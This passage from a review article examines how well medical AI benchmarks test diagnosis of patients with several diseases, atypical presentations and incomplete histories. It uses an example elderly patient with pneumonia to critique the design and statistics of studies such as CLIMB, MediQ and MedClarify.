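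GPT-5.6 nearly always used all 20 questions and found both diseases in 17 percent of the two-disease patients. The tree asked seven or eight questions on average and found both in 82 percent. A separate classifier found both diseases in 46 percent of these patients from the answers GPT-5.6 had collected, and in 73 percent from the tree's answers. GPT-5.6 found both in only 26 percent even when it read the entire record. So it chose less useful questions than the tree and made poor use of the answers.

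Two errors that doctors also make might explain this. Anchoring is sticking with the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Satisfaction of search, a term from radiology, is stopping after finding one abnormality, so a radiologist who spots a broken rib may miss the tumor beside it.

The anchoring experiment used 195 patients, each with two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice, starting once with a complaint from each disease. It identified the disease behind the opening complaint 65 percent of the time and the other disease 32 percent of the time. Its final list included the first disease but not the second in 47 percent of interviews, and both in 17 percent. Each disease supplied the opening complaint once, so the gap can't come from one being easier to recognize. Gemma-4 showed a smaller gap, 58 percent against 41.

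For Mrs. Ames, the diagnosis would then depend partly on what the neighbor says. If he says she is confused, the model might look for an infection or a stroke, but if he says her ankles have been swelling, it might diagnose a heart problem.

Kesmen and colleagues then varied only the early symptoms. For 97 patients, the opening complaint came with either two symptoms of the first disease alone or two that both diseases share. GPT-5.6 named the second disease in 51 percent of interviews with the shared symptoms and 37 percent of the others. It named both diseases in 32 percent and 27 percent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The model mostly switched to the second disease instead of adding it. This is the least certain of the experiments because it covers only one model and 21 pairs of diseases.

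Satisfaction of search explains at most part of the problem, because a longer interview didn't raise GPT-5.6's Jaccard score. The model usually stopped after about seven questions in the main interviews, so the researchers made it continue to 20 and list its diagnoses after every answer. At the end, it had found on average 1.3 of two diseases, 1.4 of three, and 1.9 of four. Most of the diagnoses it added after its natural stopping point were wrong. Kesmen and colleagues describe the models as behaving like single-hypothesis trackers, which follow the disease that the opening suggests and find another one mainly when a finding they already have points to it.

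### How far to trust these results

Merged patients don't capture how diseases interact. In CLIMB, findings from different diseases only add up, whereas in a real patient one disease or its treatment can hide signs of another, as Mrs. Ames's metoprolol can hide a racing heart. CLIMB also guarantees that each disease has a finding of its own, which real diseases may not have. Real patients may be harder to diagnose for both reasons, but they may also be easier because a doctor can order tests. DDXPlus records contain only symptoms and medical history, without the chest X-ray that would settle whether Mrs. Ames has pneumonia.

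The number of diseases to discover is a bigger difference. Most patients with multimorbidity have one new problem on top of several known ones. Mrs. Ames has known about her diabetes for years, and a doctor who reaches the pharmacy can work it out from her tablets. CLIMB has models find up to four diseases from scratch. That does happen, for instance when a feverish child has two infections, but the prevalence of chronic conditions doesn't show how often. CLIMB also has equal numbers of patients with one, two, three and four diseases, which makes the groups easy to compare but means the 10 percent average doesn't reflect the mix of patients in any clinic.

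Exact-set recovery is strict, and the closed list of answers makes it stricter by treating similar diseases as separate answers. For example, the list has both viral pharyngitis (a sore throat) and acute laryngitis (a hoarse voice). A model that named only one of them for a patient with both would fail, although the usual treatment for either is rest and fluids. Missing a blood clot in the lung would count as the same failure. The Jaccard score gives partial credit but also ignores how dangerous the missing disease is. But the list also makes the test easier than diagnosis in a clinic, where doctors have no such list.

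The choice of models is the strongest reason to expect better results from other models. Four of the six were "Flash" versions, which companies make to be fast and cheap, and Gemma-4 is also small. Kesmen and colleagues also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, partly because of cost and partly because earlier research found that extra reasoning didn't prevent models from losing accuracy in long conversations. That research is relevant to the interviews but not to the full-information test, which involves no conversation. Gemini fell from 76 to 23 percent on that test, and a model that reasoned longer about the record might have checked whether one disease explained all the findings.

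The comparisons within CLIMB are more convincing than the percentages. GPT-5.6 found different things in the same patient when the interview started with a different disease, and neither the strict scoring nor the artificial mix of diseases can easily explain that difference.

### Real records with several diagnoses

In *Dr. Assistant*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Baidu collected 242 cases from real patients, each with one to six diagnoses, and had models interview a simulated patient based on each case. They scored the answers by recall, the average credit over the patient's true diagnoses. To assign credit, they converted every diagnosis into a code from the International Classification of Diseases and gave 1 for the same code and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 for progressively less similar codes.

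GPT-5's recall was 0.53 for patients with one diagnosis, 0.43 for two, 0.40 for three and 0.38 for four. This decline is less steep than in CLIMB, but the scores measure different things. Recall doesn't fall when a model adds a wrong disease, and a near miss earns partial credit. Suppose a patient's record lists "pneumonia, unspecified" (J18.9) and heart failure, and the model answers only "bacterial pneumonia" (J15.9). The two pneumonia codes are in the same block, which earns 0.4, and the missing heart failure earns 0, so recall is 0.2. Partial credit can also be too low, since a doctor might well consider the pneumonia answer correct. A recall of 0.53 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 got 53 percent of the diagnoses right.

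GPT-5 listed about 1.8 diagnoses per case on average, which helps explain why its recall drops for patients with four. Guo and colleagues trained their own model to conduct such interviews, and it scored 0.54, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.55 for patients with one, two, three and four diagnoses. This is some evidence that training can reduce the drop. But the groups with many diagnoses must be small in a set of 242 cases, and Guo and colleagues left out patients who needed a biopsy or further examinations.

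*LingxiDiagBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatric benchmark, treats depression combined with anxiety as its own category. It contains 16,000 synthetic Chinese consultations modeled on records from the Shanghai Mental Health Center. When models interviewed simulated patients and had to tell depression from anxiety, with no patients who had both, the best score was 92.3 percent. When the choices were depression, anxiety, both, or something else, the best score was 43.0 percent.

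Xu and colleagues present the 43.0 percent as a result on recognizing comorbidity, but it is the accuracy over all four categories. Part of the drop comes from the larger number of choices, since blind guessing would score 25 percent instead of 50. Another part comes from the "something else" category, which covers disorders as different as schizophrenia and insomnia. Isolating the effect of having both disorders would require the scores for those patients alone. When the models were given finished conversations to read instead of conducting them, a simple program that counted words scored 47.9 percent on the four-way task, slightly better than every language model. The language models date from 2025 and early 2026, and most were small or inexpensive versions.

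*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the work of a family doctor. Ten models received medical records, and a panel of three general practitioners graded their diagnoses and treatment plans against criteria that experts had written for each case. In 45 cases, the task included identifying other diseases or complications. DeepSeek-R1 fell short in 8 of these, OpenAI's o1-preview in 17, GPT-4o in 26, and the worst model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, in 31.

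The models missed some conditions and wrongly diagnosed others. In a case of high blood fats, almost all the models missed the patient's severe fatty liver. In another, two models diagnosed kidney damage from diabetes in a patient who didn't meet the criteria for it. All ten models are old by now, so the rates are out of date. But the benchmark counts these errors separately, so a missed fatty liver shows up even when the main diagnosis is right.

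### Treating one disease without harming another

Naming all of Mrs. Ames's conditions is useful mainly because it changes her treatment. Clarithromycin, an antibiotic often used for pneumonia, can strengthen the effect of glipizide and push her blood sugar dangerously low. Fluids through a drip help many patients with a severe infection, but too much can overload a failing heart. Advice that is sound for each disease separately can be dangerous for her. A diagnostic score doesn't measure whether a model avoids these dangers, since the model could name all three diseases and still choose the wrong antibiotic.

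Some benchmarks score treatment. Li and colleagues graded the models' treatment plans, and only DeepSeek-R1 scored above 70, with 77. *PsychBench* has separate tasks for recommending medication and managing a patient's illness over time. An average over all cases doesn't show whether a model considered a patient's other diseases, because a plan for someone with one disease counts as much as a plan for someone with five.

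Paired cases would test more directly whether a model accounts for a patient's other conditions. A benchmark could present the same case of pneumonia twice, once with diabetes and heart failure and once without, and score whether the model adjusts the antibiotic and the amount of fluid appropriately. A model that gave the same textbook treatment both times might pass the healthier version but would fail the pair.

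## Do benchmarks include atypical presentations?

A patient with pneumonia may have no fever and hardly any cough. Whether a benchmark includes enough atypical presentations like this depends on how common they are in practice. Studies of heart attacks and of infections in older people give some idea of how common they are.

### Heart attacks without chest pain

In a US registry of 1.14 million people treated for heart attacks between 1994 and 2006, 35.4 percent arrived without chest pain, according to an MDedge report on an analysis by John Canto and colleagues. The share was 42.0 percent among women and 30.7 percent among men. The definition of chest pain was broad and included chest pressure and pain in the arm, neck or jaw. NEJM's 2012 blog post *Reality Check* questioned the figures because the GRACE registry had found chest pain in 94 percent of men and 92 percent of women.

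*Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* (Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,418 calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and medical helpline about people who turned out to have a heart attack. Staff recorded 24.2 percent of the calls under a complaint other than chest pain. That figure may include people who did have chest pain, such as a man with a tight chest who mostly talked about his breathing, because staff could choose only one complaint per call. But it leaves out nursing home residents and people who were unconscious, who may be less likely to report chest pain.

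How often atypical presentations are recorded also depends on who records them. In a Brazilian hospital network, emergency physicians recorded neither chest pain nor upper-belly pain in 3.2 percent of heart attacks. The share was 11.0 percent when cardiologists assessed later patients remotely (Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*). Both groups of doctors had learned the same criteria. The cardiologists' patients were slightly older and came from different years, but that probably doesn't explain a threefold gap.

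Age makes a large difference too. In one emergency department, chest pain was the main complaint of 85.2 percent of younger heart attack patients but only 56.8 percent of older ones (*Diagnostic performance of point-of-care and central laboratory cardiac troponin assays*). The study included only 125 heart attacks, so these percentages are uncertain.

Missing these patients can harm them. In Copenhagen, 90 percent of heart attack patients with chest pain got an emergency ambulance, compared with 40 percent of those without it. Among the patients whom the Brazilian emergency physicians assessed, 9.0 percent of those without chest or upper-belly pain died in the hospital, compared with 1.3 percent of those with typical chest pain. Some of that gap may exist because the patients without pain were sicker to begin with.

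### Infections in older people

Among adults with infections, the difference in fever between older and younger patients is fairly small. *Is age associated with different vital signs in adults presenting to hospital*, a review of 132 studies, found that older adults were 11 percent less likely than younger ones to have a fever, and their average temperature was only 0.14°C lower. If 60 of 100 younger patients had a fever, about 53 of 100 older ones would. Older patients were also about 50 percent more likely to breathe fast, as Mrs. Ames does in the exam version of her case. Nearly all of the studies had a high risk of bias.

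Symptoms seem to differ more than temperatures do. *Delirium in Older Patients With COVID-19 Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 817 patients aged 65 or over. Of these, 28 percent had delirium (sudden confusion), and 37 percent of the patients with delirium had no typical symptoms such as cough or fever. That is about 85 people, or one in ten of all the patients.

Doctors can overlook such patients even when they are looking for the disease. In Glasgow, they suspected Covid-19 in all the older patients who came with a respiratory illness, but in only 61 percent of those who had fallen or fainted, according to *Atypical presentations in the hospitalised older adult testing positive for SARS-CoV-2*. *Evaluation of the clinical characteristics and risk factors for in-hospital mortality* reports that older patients with bacteria in their blood were more likely to die if they didn't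 meet the standard criteria for inflammation, which include fever and a fast pulse.

### Too vague for an exam, too ordinary for a journal

An exam question needs one answer that its writer can defend as the most likely. That is hard when a heart attack causes no chest pain. In the emergency department with the 125 heart attacks, about 600 of the 2,163 patients came with unspecific complaints, and the published percentages imply that about seven of those had a heart attack. If a question described one of these seven only as tired and unwell on arrival, "heart attack" couldn't be the right answer, because almost everyone else with that description had something else.

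The question writer can fix this by adding an electrocardiogram or a blood test that shows damage to the heart. But then the model only has to interpret the result, whereas the doctor had to think of ordering the test for a tired 80-year-old woman. Similarly, Mrs. Ames's exam question mentions the crackles over her right lung, which a doctor would have to think to listen for. This is one reason a high exam score is weak evidence of how well a model handles atypical cases, even if the exam includes some.

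Journals prefer unusual cases and will publish a case of a common disease only if its presentation is very odd. A heart attack felt only in the throat might qualify, but one that causes nausea and tiredness in an 80-year-old woman is probably too familiar to cardiologists. Patients like her can therefore be scarce both in exam sets such as MedQA and in case-report sets such as CUPCase.

Computer-generated cases can have the same gap. *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) simulated consultations about headaches and facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses from migraine to bleeding around the brain. With a full history, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5 percent of the time. The cases include many rare diseases and emergencies, but the software that generated them gave every patient symptoms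 that met the official criteria for the diagnosis.

### Twenty-five vignettes from 2024

The most direct test of common diseases with atypical presentations is small and old. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation*, Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) used 25 vignettes from a special issue of a Japanese journal for general physicians. In March 2024 they gave each one, in Japanese, to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and asked for a list of diagnoses in order of likelihood. The model received the history, examination and laboratory results, but no images.

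Two physicians graded the cases from 1 (closest to typical) to 4 (markedly atypical). They used a definition from earlier research, under which a presentation is atypical if it lacks the features that are most frequent in patients with the disease, that appear when the disease is advanced, or that textbooks list. Features with unexpected values could also make a case atypical. If the two disagreed, they discussed the case with a third physician until they reached a consensus. A case of asthma got a 1, one of shingles a 2, one of adrenal failure a 3 and one of appendicitis a 4.

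| Grade | Cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 25 | 3 | 11 |

These counts come from the list of individual cases. Shikino and colleagues' summary gives four for grade 1 instead of five, but only five fits their total of 11.

The first five diagnoses included the correct one in 9 of the 15 less atypical cases (grades 1 and 2) and 2 of the 10 more atypical ones. The published p-value for this difference is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable for groups this small, gives about 0.10. The trend is plausible, but 25 cases are too few to establish it.

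The study also can't separate atypicality from other kinds of difficulty, because it has no typical cases of the same diseases for comparison. Each of the 25 vignettes came with the wrong diagnosis that doctors had made at first, so even the six mildest cases had already misled a doctor. That may be why ChatGPT ranked the right answer first in only one of those six. Grade 4 includes acute leukemia, which is not a common disease. The agreement score of 0.84 is for physicians' judgments of whether ChatGPT's answers matched the right diagnoses, not for the grades, so we don't know how often two doctors would give a case the same grade.

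No one seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4's 12 percent for first-ranked diagnoses is a poor guide to current models.

*Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* found a similar pattern in real patients. It examined an AI symptom checker, a program that suggests diagnoses based on a patient's complaints. The program's accuracy was about 40 percent lower for atypical presentations than for typical ones, and about 30 percent lower for uncommon diseases than for common ones.

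### Mixing sources, and counting errors

In *MTDiag*, published in August 2026, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues try to cover cases ranging from ordinary to unusual by combining three sources. The dataset has 1.3 million computer-generated patients from DDXPlus (which CLIMB also used), 68,346 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department, and 415 cases from published reports. They converted them all to one format so that a simulated patient can answer a model's questions about any of them. They haven't tested any models on the dataset yet, so there are no scores to compare by source.

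Such scores wouldn't isolate the effect of atypical presentation anyway, because the case reports also have rarer diseases than the hospital records, and models may have seen the reports in training. Common diseases with atypical presentations are mostly in the emergency records, which don't distinguish them from typical cases. In the computer-generated part, the patient's opening complaint is a randomly chosen finding, so some patients start with an unusual one, but not for the reasons that real patients do, or as often.

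Which emergency patients a dataset includes also matters. Chouayfati and colleagues removed everyone who had come by ambulance, to keep only people who might have asked a chatbot instead. Mrs. Ames would have been included because her neighbor drove her, but if he had called an ambulance for the same pneumonia, she would have been excluded.

In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) trained a small model to interview patients and tested it on 275 simulated patients based on emergency records. The model could name up to four diagnoses, and in 162 cases none of them was right. Won and colleagues attributed 21 of these errors (13.0 percent) to atypical presentations in older people. One patient with a fall, confusion and tiredness had a urinary infection, but the model suggested a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain or Parkinson's disease. Another with a fall, confusion and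 trouble speaking had pneumonia, but the model suggested a stroke.

The 13.0 percent is a share of the errors. Won and colleagues don't report how many of the 275 patients were older people with atypical presentations, so the model's error rate for this group is unknown. If there were 25 such patients, the model missed 84 percent of them, compared with 59 percent of all patients. If there were 42, it missed half and did slightly better on them than on the rest.

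Some of these errors are also debatable. Stroke should be the first suspicion when a patient has a fall, confusion and trouble speaking, so the model's mistake was leaving pneumonia off its list. The reference diagnosis can be wrong too. The review of vital signs cites studies suggesting that emergency departments often diagnose infections that aren't there. The model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by 2026 standards.

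### Putting a number on "atypical"

Won and colleagues' count and the Japanese grades both depend on someone deciding which presentations are atypical, which is difficult because atypicality is a matter of degree and depends on the patient's age and sex. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, an international standard for diagnosing heart attacks, discourages the words "typical" and "atypical" because doctors more often call women's symptoms atypical, which may delay their diagnosis. It also states that chest pain is about equally common in women and men who have heart attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the US registry, where 42 percent of women and 31 percent of men had no chest pain.

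A benchmark can avoid the word "atypical" by estimating how likely the findings are in a person of the patient's age and sex who has the disease, or P(findings | disease, age, sex). In the study with 125 heart attacks, the probability of a complaint other than chest pain was about 0.43 in older patients and 0.15 in younger ones. In the Copenhagen calls, it was 0.31 for women and 0.21 for men. A heart attack without chest pain is therefore ordinary in an older woman and much less so in a young man.

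With several findings, the raw probability is misleading because it shrinks with every fact in the vignette, making even a textbook case look improbable. A better measure is how likely the patient's findings are relative to the textbook picture. The table shows this comparison for Mrs. Ames, using invented numbers and assuming that the three findings are independent.

| Probability, given pneumonia | Age 40 | Age 82 |
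|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Marked cough | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Clear head | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| All three (textbook picture) | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| None of the three (Mrs. Ames) | 0.0006 | 0.03 |
| Mrs. Ames relative to the textbook picture | about 1/1,000 | about 1/10 |

Her presentation is about a tenth as likely as the textbook one at 82, but would be about a thousandth as likely at 40. A benchmark could publish this ratio with each item, so researchers could group scores by it without agreeing on where "atypical" begins. The independence assumption probably exaggerates how unusual her presentation is, since a confused patient may forget to mention her cough. Someone with enough hospital records could count how often each combination occurs.

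MTDiag is one possible source for the symptom frequencies. It weights symptoms from 1.0 for those every patient has down to 0.1 for very rare ones, based on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalog of disease features. Chouayfati and colleagues propose the weights for scoring whether a model asked relevant questions, but the weights could also help grade how atypical a presentation is. However, they are coarse and don't account for age. The catalog was also built mainly for rare genetic diseases, so it may be least useful for common ones like pneumonia.

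A benchmark would also need to record how well the findings fit other diseases, because an unusual finding doesn't always make a case harder. Rust-colored phlegm is uncommon in pneumonia but makes it easier to diagnose. Pneumonia that causes confusion without a fever is hard to diagnose because those findings fit a stroke, low blood sugar and many other conditions at least as well.

### Have the models read enough?

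One could reasonably reply that language models should be good at atypical presentations. Doctors learn partly from the patients they happen to see, whereas a model has trained on far more textbooks and case reports than anyone could read. Much of the knowledge about these presentations is also old. The review of vital signs quotes the physician William Osler, who wrote in 1892 that pneumonia in old age can come on without a chill and with only a slight cough.

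If asked directly, almost any current model would presumably confirm that pneumonia can cause confusion, but a diagnostic benchmark should test whether the model suggests pneumonia without a hint when a case describes a confused woman.

Matched cases could test this. Each pair would describe two patients with the same disease, age and sex, and the same tests available on request, but only one would have the textbook symptoms. If wide reading is enough, current models should lose little accuracy on the patient without them, and less than doctors do. The test would need far more than 25 cases. With 200 of each kind and accuracy between 80 and 90 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, small enough to detect a ten-point drop.

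The benchmark would also need confused older patients who have had a stroke. Otherwise a model could score well by suspecting pneumonia in every confused patient.

A further comparison would show whether models rely on published descriptions to recognize atypical presentations. Medical literature describes some of these presentations at length, such as the painless heart attack, and barely mentions others that appear in hospital records. If models do well on the first kind and poorly on the second, they are relying on those descriptions, and a benchmark made from published cases will overestimate how well they handle the second kind.

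## Do benchmarks test incomplete histories?

A history can also contain a wrong answer, which hides the true fact as effectively as a gap does. Each of these four problems needs a different remedy.

| Why the fact is missing | With Mrs. Ames | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | The neighbor saw her at lunchtime, when she was fine | Asking him |
| The patient doesn't know | She can't name her tablets | Another source, such as the pharmacy |
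| The patient gets it wrong | She says she takes her tablets every day, but she stopped a week ago | Checking her answer against something else |
| The record omits it | A nurse counted her breaths and didn't write the number down | Counting again, or deciding without it |

Most of the benchmarks in this section test whether a model asks for missing facts that are available on request. Some remove facts entirely, as in a poorly kept record. Patients who don't know the answer appear mainly by accident, when a model asks about something the hidden case file doesn't cover. The benchmarks almost never include patients who give wrong answers.

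People often leave out relevant information even when they don't have to rely on memory. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave people in Britain a written medical scenario and had them consult a chatbot as if it had happened to them. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the information needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant seems to have held facts back on purpose to test the chatbot. A feverish patient relying on memory would probably leave out more.

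### Deleting facts from a finished case

The simplest way to make a history incomplete is to delete part of a complete one, as *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) did with 469 cases from MedQA, the interactive benchmark MediQ, and the picture quizzes of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study sorted the facts in each case into six kinds: symptoms, social history, past illnesses, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging results. It then deleted one kind at a time and compared the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the incomplete and complete cases.

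Deleting the laboratory results lowered scores by 19.8 percentage points and deleting the imaging results lowered them by 16.6, compared with 7.2 for the symptoms and 7.1 for the examination findings.

These numbers measure how much a fact adds once the test results are back, but not how much it helped someone order the right tests. They therefore don't show that what a patient says matters less than a blood test. Wong and colleagues deleted one kind of fact and left the other five in place, and the facts in a finished case overlap. If we delete the diabetes and the glipizide from the exam question about Mrs. Ames, her normal glucose result still rules out low blood sugar. In the emergency department, knowing about the diabetes is one of the reasons someone would measure her glucose.

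Some questions barely need the history. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a mid-sized open model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the questions in MediQ, which come from MedQA and the skin cases in CRAFT-MD. In one condition the model got the full description, and in the other it got only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In both, it saw the question and the answer options but couldn't ask anything.

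| Part of MediQ | Opening information only | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD (skin cases) | 69% | 91% |
| MedQA, development questions | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test questions | 58% | 86% |

The 69 percent comes from only 140 skin cases. The MedQA scores come from more than 2,500 questions and are about ten points lower, but still far above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing. After correcting for lucky guesses, a score of 58 percent means the model could answer about 44 percent of the test questions with almost no history.

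Part of this is legitimate, since age, sex and complaint narrow down the possibilities for a doctor too. But the answer options and the wording of the question also help. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) also tested GPT-3.5 on the MedQA questions with no patient information, and it still got about 37 percent right.

On these questions, a model that conducts an interview and scores 58 percent has done no better than one that asked nothing. Researchers who report an interview score should therefore also report the same model's score without an interview.

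Huang and colleagues propose a fix in a benchmark that covers logic, mathematics and biology as well as medicine. They build families of cases that open identically but have different answers. In a family based on Mrs. Ames, four confused 82-year-old women would have the same opening, but one would have pneumonia, one a stroke, one low blood sugar and one a urinary infection. A model that always answered "urinary infection" would be right once in four, even if that was a sensible guess. This makes the benchmark less realistic, because the four diseases aren't equally common. For the medical part, the researchers took decision trees from guidelines and textbooks and withheld the last few facts on the path to each answer. Across their tests, models often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. In the medical part, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the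 model ended up with every fact it needed.

### Releasing the facts in stages

Doctors learn the facts about a real patient over hours or days, and some researchers imitate this by revealing a case in stages, as CPC-Bench does with its case conferences. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette starts with the patient's story and continues through examination and laboratory results. Along the way, the models had to list possible diagnoses, choose tests, make a final diagnosis and recommend treatment.

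The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the early list of possible diagnoses, with a failure rate "often exceeding 0.80". Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the stronger claim that all the models failed at this step more than 80 percent of the time.

The failure measure is very strict, so this result does not necessarily mean the models were useless at the start of a case. Many of the questions have several correct options, and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model has an independent 85 percent chance of judging each of ten options correctly, it will get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰), so its failure rate will be about 80 percent. Questions about the final diagnosis leave less room for partial mistakes.

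On the paper's other measure, average accuracy, all 21 models scored between 81 and 90 percent across all questions. Accuracy on the early lists was about 8 points lower than on questions about choosing tests and about 21 points lower than on final diagnoses. The models were therefore weaker on the early lists, but "fails 80 percent of the time" doesn't mean that they missed the patient's disease in 80 percent of cases. A list for Mrs. Ames would fail if it left out pneumonia, or if it included pneumonia, stroke and low blood sugar but left out a side effect of her tablets.

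Rao and colleagues combine the five kinds of question into one score, PrIME-LLM, which is meant to reward models that do evenly well. They plot the five accuracies on the spokes of a pentagon and measure the area inside. With accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the pentagon, the score is

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

A model with 0.82 everywhere scores 0.672. A model with 0.9 on four kinds and 0.5 on the fifth has the same average and scores 0.666, so the score barely penalizes uneven performance. It mostly squares the average, which spreads the models out. The best models got 0.78 and the worst 0.64, roughly the squares of 0.88 and 0.80. The failure rates are more informative about the early stage than this score.

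The results probably understate what these models could do, because the researchers left the optional reasoning settings off. Newer models have also since overtaken the most recent ones in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The vignettes are public, though, so they may have been in the training data, which could have inflated the scores. The same pattern appeared in 2023, when *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* found ChatGPT weakest on the early list of possible diagnoses across 36 vignettes from the same manual.

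Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, tested four models on 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models first received the history and named three possible diagnoses, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the examination and test results.

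| Correct diagnosis | From the history (ranked first) | After the test results |
|---|---|---|
| COPD, four models | 82–89% | 82–93% |
| Polychondritis, DeepSeek-V3 | 32% | 71% |
| Polychondritis, Doubao 1.5 | 36% | 79% |
| Polychondritis, Kimi K1.5 | 11% | 25% |
| Polychondritis, Leftdoctor GPT | 7% | 29% |

The history was nearly enough to diagnose COPD, and the test results made a large difference for the rare disease. But Wang and colleagues chose cases with a clear main diagnosis, excluded patients whose other illnesses might confuse the diagnosis, and included nobody with a different lung disease. A model that diagnosed COPD in every breathless older patient would look excellent on these cases, but it would miss heart failure in a woman like Mrs. Ames.

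In both studies, the model received the next batch of facts whatever it had answered, so a poor first list of diagnoses did not limit the information it got later. A doctor who doesn't think of pneumonia, by contrast, may never order the chest X-ray. Staged release tests how well a model revises its opinion, but testing whether it would have asked for the missing information requires a different design.

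### Making the model ask

MediQ was an early attempt at that design. Li and colleagues split each patient description into single facts and give the tested model only the opening information, the question and its answer options. At each turn, the model either asks the patient a question or gives its answer. GPT-3.5 plays the patient, using the full list of facts to reply with the relevant ones. For Mrs. Ames, the model would start with "82-year-old woman, confusion" and five answer options. If it asked about medicines, the simulated patient would name all three.

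When Li and colleagues simply gave models the option to ask questions, accuracy fell by an average of 11.3 percent, in relative terms, compared with the same models answering straight away from the same opening information. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the MedQA questions fell from about 46 to 42 percent, against 56 percent with the full description. For most patients, no model asked any questions.

Li and colleagues investigated why GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it asked questions than when it answered straight away. It repeated questions and asked about things the record didn't cover, which filled the conversation with useless exchanges. When the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, accuracy rose 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above what the model scored by answering straight away. So the questions had brought in useful facts, but the model had trouble using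 them in a conversation.

At each turn, the best version of their system rated its confidence on a five-point scale and explained the rating. It did this three times, averaged the ratings, and answered only when the average was high enough. This closed about half of the performance gap between having only the opening information and having the full description.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, but later studies with other simulated patients found similar results. Li and colleagues mention earlier work with CRAFT-MD in which models failed to draw out a patient's full history. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated consultations, where models that excelled on MedQA did poorly when they had to gather the facts through dialogue.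 *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on 468 cases and found accuracy 12.75 percent lower when the models had to question a simulated patient than when they read the full case.

Wong and colleagues built a system that assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis and asks the question that should reduce uncertainty most. Suppose pneumonia, urinary infection, stroke and low blood sugar are equally likely for Mrs. Ames, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A question that singles out stroke, such as whether one arm is weak, leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits the rest of the time. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the question reduces uncertainty by 0.81 bits. A question that separates the two infections from the other two diagnoses reduces it by 1 bit whatever the answer, so the system would ask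 that one first.

In the hardest test, Wong and colleagues hid all six kinds of fact at once and let the system question a simulated patient. The system's accuracy was 26.9 points higher than when the same model answered without asking questions. A simpler version that asked whatever seemed sensible came within 5.7 points of the full system. Most of the gain therefore came from asking roughly ten questions, and a smaller part from choosing them well.

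The calculation also relies on the patient's answers pointing toward the right diagnosis. Asking about fever is the obvious way to separate infections from other diagnoses. But Mrs. Ames has no fever, so her honest "no" would push the system away from the right diagnosis unless it accounted for how often older people with pneumonia have no fever.

### Newer models in a harder interview

Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 blood cancer cases written by a hematologist. The cases were new, so no model could have seen them. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, the first week on a ward, and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the model can request one item of information per turn until it commits to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

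The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 percent on diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment combined, and the average was 56 percent. The average was 67 percent for diagnosis alone and 44 percent for the alternatives. Models requested 57 percent of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, when the genetic results that determine the treatment become available.

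Models that requested more information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limit is information-seeking and that medical knowledge isn't the problem. The evidence for this is incomplete, because a stronger model may both know more and ask more, and a correlation across 32 models can't separate the two effects. Giving the models every item without their having to ask, as MediQ does in its full-information condition, would have separated them.

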